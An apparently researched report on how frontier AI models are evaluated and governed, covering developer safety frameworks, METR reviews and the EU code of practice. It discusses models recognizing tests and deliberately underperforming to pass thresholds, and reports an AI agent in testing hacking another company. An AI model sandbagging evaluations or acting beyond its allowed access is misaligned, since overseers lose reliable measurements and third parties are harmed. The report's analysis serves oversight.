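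A good grade on AILuminate means that a chatbot seldom gives harmful answers, but the underlying model may still have dangerous knowledge. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but always refuses to explain would do well, and so would a model that knows nothing about chemistry. Only the first becomes dangerous if someone gets around its safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation has to distinguish between them, usually by testing with the refusals switched off.

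### Models that recognize a test

AILuminate's hidden prompts protect it from memorization, but a model may still recognize that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. In one exchange it told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Newer models do this too. The safety laboratory Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI published its technical report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It advised readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

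A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it. Suppose a model can solve 70 of the 100 hacking tasks in the hypothetical standard, which has a threshold of 60. If it recognizes 40% of those 70 as tests and fails them on purpose, it scores 42 and its developer may release it. The test would seem far from saturated, although it had already stopped measuring what the model can do.

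Apollo's 41.1% figure measures how often GPT-6 Astra recognized a test, not how often it changed its answers as a result. The figure may be too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Recognition also makes it harder to compare versions of a test. If a model scores lower on a new version, the new tasks may be harder, or they may be easier to recognize as a test.

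## Tests that developers write and revise themselves

If a model may have recognized a test, the developer usually decides how much to trust its low score. Leading companies do this by following safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A framework lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous, the safeguards it promises once a model has them, and the conditions under which it would stop. California law and the European Union's code of practice now rely on these documents, but each company can revise its own.

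METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve cover how the company will update its policy, but only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full ability in tests.

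### Who approves a new version

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to its framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the company doesn't have to give outsiders any notice. By contrast, Euro NCAP gave carmakers more than three years' warning of the general direction of its 2026 tests.

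Anthropic (2026) keeps every version of the policy since 2023 public on its page about the policy and gives dated reasons for the changes. In late May the page also offered marked-up comparisons for four of the revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Unlike that page, 3GPP's records also show the proposals that failed.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat descriptions on which the company bases its thresholds. Each hazard has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way.

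### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. 3GPP takes 18 to 24 months to complete a release.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research; tests less often, with fewer fixed rules | Mixed |
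| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against any sophisticated insider | Loosened |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals do; added regular Risk Reports | Looser safeguards, more reporting |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research | Mostly reworded |
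| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | Loosened |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy followed lapses that the company itself disclosed. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model make several attempts, and the tests in one area didn't have the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and then relaxed several rules. It extended the interval between rounds of tests to six months and replaced a fixed minimum amount of computing for elicitation with a general requirement to match what real attackers would do.

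Anthropic's reasons are believable. It found that the three-month interval pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and a fixed amount of computing soon goes out of date. But being three days late is a weak reason to double the interval to six months, and no one outside the company had to agree to the change.

The timing of version 2.2 also looks bad. Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves against whom it had to protect its models eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that security standard. Anthropic argued that the insiders it excluded were few and did not much affect the risk.

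Version 3.0 added a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these as targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives completed or significantly changed goals. In October, for example, Anthropic recorded that an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters had met its target almost three months early. The company plans a further policy, on the pace of AI development, by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

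### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The second version replaced four risk levels with two thresholds and stopped tracking persuasion as a hazard. It also added a clause saying that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The changes of 2026 followed an accident in July, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

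*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. These changes tightened its safeguards, but the July attack came during testing, so a framework that concentrated on release would have missed it.

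Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 2.0, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold and dealt with models that deceive their developers. Version 3.0, that September, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both revisions tightened the framework by covering more. Adding the manipulation threshold was the opposite of OpenAI's decision about persuasion five months earlier, so two leading developers disagreed about whether similar hazards belonged in a framework.

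### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. A model can also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible.

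Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, models gain a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would gain a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

Version 3.4 also requires that progress actually accelerate before the threshold is crossed. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it steady, AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

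That text took effect on July 8, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its August Risk Report. The report concluded that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a stock market filing of November 10 based this conclusion on the models the company expected to build and its overall rate of progress. According to a technical report dated the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. The July revision probably wasn't an attempt to avoid the threshold,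 since a company trying to do that would be unlikely to announce that it had met it. The revision still shows how much discretion a developer has when it writes the definition and applies it within days.

### If a rival is careless

Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a hazard if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

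Anthropic went further in version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That promise was never absolute, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

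Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, in two situations. If it has strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them. But if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, not necessarily a delay.

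These promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and the condition about competitors would fail because it requires all of them to have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not committed to it.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, and it is hard to see how one company could answer it alone. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. By giving up its firm commitment in advance, it also reduced any pressure the commitment might have put on rivals.

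The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the change among his reasons for doubting Anthropic, along with a weaker compliance document that he says sets no binding rules for models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, records the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the changes as necessary for flexibility and points to costly steps the company has taken, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's AI law. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows the others what is possible.

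Comparison with rivals has a flaw even if every developer applies it honestly. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%. Another developer then relaxes its safeguards and adds half a percentage point, which looks small beside 5%. If four developers each do this, they add two points, twice the original 1%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful company.

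If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic now requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report, and the company must say openly when it thinks the industry's total risk is high.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

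They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The answer was 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve the most in governance by copying one another. Only Anthropic had documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best practices in the industry earn only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

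The low totals partly reflect the scoring criteria. Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier paper they took their approach from. They scored companies' written commitments rather than their practices, and their judgments are partly subjective. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not measure the current policy.

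Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and this finding does not depend on the exact scores. They point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### From biology questions to trials with people

Written thresholds are hard to turn into tests, as those for biology show. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold is similar but uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. A fixed baseline matters because search engines and rival chatbots also improve. If testers compared each new model with the tools already available at the time, every model might seem to add little, even as the total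 help available to an attacker grew.

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about biology and laboratory methods. Developers can run them on every model within hours, but leading models soon score near the maximum, and a right answer shows only that the model has the knowledge. Testers then compare the model with experts, for example by having specialists grade its long answers on planning or troubleshooting. The comparison makes the score easier to interpret, since a model that beats most virologists at diagnosing a failed experiment knows something useful. But it doesn't show whether someone without training could use the model's advice.

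Only a human uplift study can show that. Many such studies ask volunteers for a written plan, which is quick to grade. In a laboratory trial, volunteers have to carry out the work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial in mid-2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a set of harmless laboratory tasks and randomly assigned them to two groups, one that could use leading AI models as well as the internet and one that could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

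### Why a high score and no measured help can both be true

A question set tests a model on questions that an expert has already worded, so the model may be able to answer some that a novice would never think to ask. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, recognize good advice, and then carry it out with little practice.

Small improvements are also hard to detect in multi-step work. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 65%, the chance of finishing rises by about half, to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need over 900 people in each group, and Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80.

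Their other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate on a typical task.

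Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, says that Anthropic has seen worrying results in its own trials of biological help and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, since newer models or different tasks could explain the difference. Their trial took place about six months before it was published, and developers had released newer models by then. A safety framework that waited for laboratory trials would always be based on results from older models, but question sets test only knowledge.

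### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated its models as having reached the lower biological threshold, so it now relies on safeguards such as classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. These safeguards can also fail, and in August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

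The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, and take such a weapon from design to use. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt seems justified, because nobody can safely test the whole project, so evaluators have to test parts of it and judge how the parts would combine. They also have few specialists to compare the model with. If a model improves at the one part that had been holding attackers back, its score on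 the other parts may barely change.

### METR's check on Anthropic's own judgment

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and METR has reviewed parts of both reports issued so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported the claim.

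The August report covered more powerful models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised two of the thresholds it used to judge them by the time the August report appeared. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that its models might act against human interests, from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version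 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that depends on limited capability becomes less reliable with each new model. The same reviewers could agree with a "low" rating in October and have no grounds for agreeing a few months later, even if Anthropic did not change its safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic's policy promises more freedom to reviewers who carry out a full external review, who must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like. They may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic has to commission such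 a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Trust asks for one.

METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

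## The European Union's code of practice and technical standards

Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's public report because its only agreement on what to publish was with METR. In the European Union (EU), a developer that has signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI may also keep details from the public, but it must give the regulator a full report on each of its most advanced models. It may redact the regulator's copy only where national security law requires it. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets the developers' duties, and the code describes one way to fulfill them. Formal European standards may follow.

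### What binds whom

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to reduce the risks it finds. The article does not list specific tests or set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

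These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order safeguards or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

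| Rules | Whom they bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | Every developer that offers such a model in the EU | In force; enforceable for newer models |
| Code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that chose to sign | In use |
| European standards for these models | Nobody | Not yet in place |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Mainly the providers of those systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

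The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

The original Act let the Commission extend the code to companies like Meta. The Commission could have approved the code through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, which would have given it general validity across the EU. The EU removed that power in July 2026 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers said they did so because the code has limited legal effect and creates no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that anyone who follows a document obeys the law. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office may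 still find that the signatory has broken the Act.

### Tests without a fixed list

The Safety and Security chapter requires developers to assess every model it covers for four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market and run lighter tests at set points during development. For each hazard, they define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and then decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. Developers therefore set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

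The chapter is much more demanding about how developers run their tests. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and with at least the tools the model is expected to have in normal use. Developers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They should give evaluation teams enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. Their report to the AI Office must explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The regulator should therefore see more about elicitation than Reed and colleagues could find in developers' public reports.

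The chapter gives question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods but doesn't prescribe any particular test. Developers must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", and add that it goes beyond best practice. Best practice is what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. A developer may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

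An open term like this can't become outdated the way a list can. A law that had required SWE-bench Verified, and then the replacement OpenAI recommended, would have needed two amendments in less than five months. Under the code, a developer should change its tests without waiting for an amendment. It must also update its report on a model if new evidence undermines the tests it used, or if testing methods improve materially.

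The term is weak because someone has to decide what it means. Suppose most developers allow one attempt at each task in the hypothetical hacking standard, and a model tested this way stays below the threshold. A university group then shows that the model exceeds the threshold when allowed ten attempts. Using the code's definitions, a developer could argue that ten attempts are still an experiment and one is the accepted practice, while the AI Office could use the same definitions to reply that the university's method is now the forefront of research.

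The definition also starts from a level that developers set themselves. If they all test lightly, light testing becomes best practice, and the code doesn't specify how far beyond best practice the state of the art must be. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on the contents of safety frameworks. Signatories already have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, for applying the code consistently. It could spread good methods quickly, but a group of developers could also settle on methods that none of them finds inconvenient.

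Each time a developer updates its framework or its report on a model, the code requires it to add a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. This would address one complaint from Stelling and colleagues, who found companies weakening commitments without clear justification. But the tests themselves have no shared version number. Two developers can both truthfully say they used state-of-the-art biology tests in March, even if their tasks, scoring and elicitation differ too much for anyone to compare the results.

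### When a new model can skip some of the work

A developer can avoid outside evaluation and some other duties by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.

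This comparison is risky when a benchmark is saturated. If an old model and its successor both score 95% on a biology benchmark, the successor passes this part of the check, even if it would score far higher than the old model on a harder test. Samwald and colleagues therefore require that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the developer know of no other difference that could be expected to make the new model materially more dangerous. The first requirement works only if somebody is willing to declare a popular benchmark out of date, and developers have little reason to do so when using that benchmark spares them work.

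### Independent evaluators

For models that don't qualify for this exemption, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must not control their conclusions. They should get adequate time, computing power and information, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not store or analyze their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the evaluators' questions.

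The developer still chooses the evaluator, although it must explain its choice to the AI Office. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter gives the example of a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer that goes ahead without an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means that a developer loses little if they stay scarce.

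After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. That is a stronger protection than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, since Anthropic could have vetoed that review. However, the protection applies only after release, when a dangerous model would already be in use.

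### Reviewing the code

Developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office is expected to coordinate updates to the code itself at least every two years, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary of the Commission's August 2025 opinion. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier update.

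Two years between reviews is a long time given how quickly UK AISI estimates AI hacking ability is growing. The open wording makes this interval tolerable because developers are supposed to keep improving their tests in the meantime.

The experts who led the drafting wanted a firmer arrangement. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to publish an update procedure along with the code. They proposed a regular schedule, for example every two years, so that developers would know what to expect. Emergency changes could take effect immediately, but only in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on compliance as the technology develops. The third draft of the code had an appendix on reviews, but the final chapter has none.

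### Who shaped the text

The Commission asked 13 independent experts to draft the code. Nine of them were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. Developers commented on drafts but did not write them, much like carmakers when Euro NCAP revises its tests.

Nearly 1,400 participants took part in the first round, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a report for the European Parliament's research service. The first three drafts did not satisfy the participants, and the fourth and final version came more than two months after the legal deadline of May 2, 2025. Some large technology companies complained that even the final code went beyond the AI Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups saw improvements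 but were still dissatisfied. Several European industries asked for a pause in applying the Act, but the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines.

The final text is shorter and less specific than the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10. Paul, Weiss found that the drafters had removed detail about what frameworks must contain and put more weight on general principles. The final code also has no formal performance indicators, which would have made it easier to measure whether companies kept their commitments.

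The drafters reduced the number of commitments partly to simplify the structure, so the remaining ones are not necessarily weaker. The final chapter kept outside evaluation, strong elicitation and reports to the regulator, all of which are expensive for developers or reduce their control. But general principles make it easier for a developer to argue that it has complied, and leave more for the AI Office to decide.

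One company's account shows how participants could get what they asked for. HackerOne, which helps companies run bug bounties (rewards for people who find security flaws), urged the drafters to include red-teaming, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, and bug bounties. Booth and Woolslayer write on HackerOne's behalf in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. All three measures appear in the chapter. HackerOne stands to gain business from them, but they also help to find faults, so this looks like lobbying that also served a public purpose.

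### JTC 21 and the late standards

A different group, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), writes the EU's formal standards for AI. It belongs to two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, and works mostly on high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment and medical devices. A standard becomes a harmonized standard once the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference. Companies that follow it then get a presumption of conformity, which the code does not provide. Companies can comply in other ways, but few will want to give up that legal protection.

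The Commission requested the standards on May 22, 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The original deadline for them was April 30, 2025. JTC 21 approved two documents in 2024, one on data quality and one on unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* notes that neither was a full standard. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies needed were still in development in July 2026.

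The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Their reasons included delays in finishing the standards and in appointing national authorities.

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission first proposed tying the new dates to whether the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group of systems. Under that proposal, a company with people on the committee could have postponed its own legal duties by slowing the drafting. The final law has fixed dates. The duties for the most advanced models never depended on JTC 21, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule.

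### Counting the committee's members

JTC 21 publishes no list of participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify them itself. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) classed 55% of the 143 members it counted as representatives of companies or consultancies. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic", because these standards deal with fundamental rights as well as technical matters.

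The count shows that industry had more members than all other groups together, but not who wrote the drafts, who attended regularly or whose proposals succeeded. Consultants are also hard to classify because they may work for large developers, small firms or public bodies. Companies also have different interests. For example, a firm that buys hiring software may prefer stricter tests than the firm that sells it.

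The main reply to such counts is that companies employ many of the people who understand AI systems well enough to write standards for them. Removing those people could leave a committee with unworkable tests. The experts who drafted the code describe a similar shortage in government, where the AI Office has to compete for a very small pool of specialists. But the need for company engineers justifies including them on a committee, not giving them a majority. Balancing the committee would still require money and staff for the other interests.

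JTC 21 has made some effort to help more people take part. Its task group on inclusiveness reviews a regular newsletter for this purpose, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A newsletter helps outsiders follow the work, but it can't replace the paid time that companies give their delegates.

Secrecy makes the committee's behavior hard to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Commission that JTC 21 published no minutes and bound its members to extensive confidentiality rules. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a key principle of standards bodies and part of a code of conduct that members hear at the start of each meeting. Neither shows outsiders who proposed a given sentence, which they can find in 3GPP's public records.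 The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the process.

Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They say that where there is serious political disagreement, the Commission should write "common specifications" itself instead of leaving the work to standards committees. This would make a public body responsible for the text, but the Commission would need many more specialists to do it well.

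JTC 21 has not been writing dangerous-capability tests, so its record is only indirect evidence about them. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request further standards, but these also concern high-risk uses, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Still, the committee's record suggests that if the EU asked the same organizations to write frontier tests, they might take more than three years, during which leading models would change several times.

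### Lobbying, capture or too few staff

Developers' influence on the drafting of the code looks like ordinary lobbying. They pushed for fewer and looser requirements and got some of what they wanted, but the independent experts kept provisions that several companies disliked. The published record doesn't show that any deletion amounted to capture.

Capture by companies is harder to rule out at JTC 21. Companies appear to have a majority on the committee, outsiders can't see the minutes, and the delay gave companies more time before costly rules applied. Capture could happen unnoticed under these conditions, but they don't prove that it did. Standards on fairness and fundamental rights are new and difficult, so a committee with no companies on it might also have been late.

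Lack of capacity is the best-supported explanation for the weaknesses in the rules for frontier models. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the safety unit. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the whole office, but the increase depends on the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy organization, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

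The shortage matters because developers run most of the tests and report the results themselves. In November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups sent EU leaders an open letter urging them to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk (2026) describes the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

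The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It still prefers to start with technical talks with developers. These talks can teach a small office a great deal, but they also make it depend on the developers' explanation of what good testing looks like.

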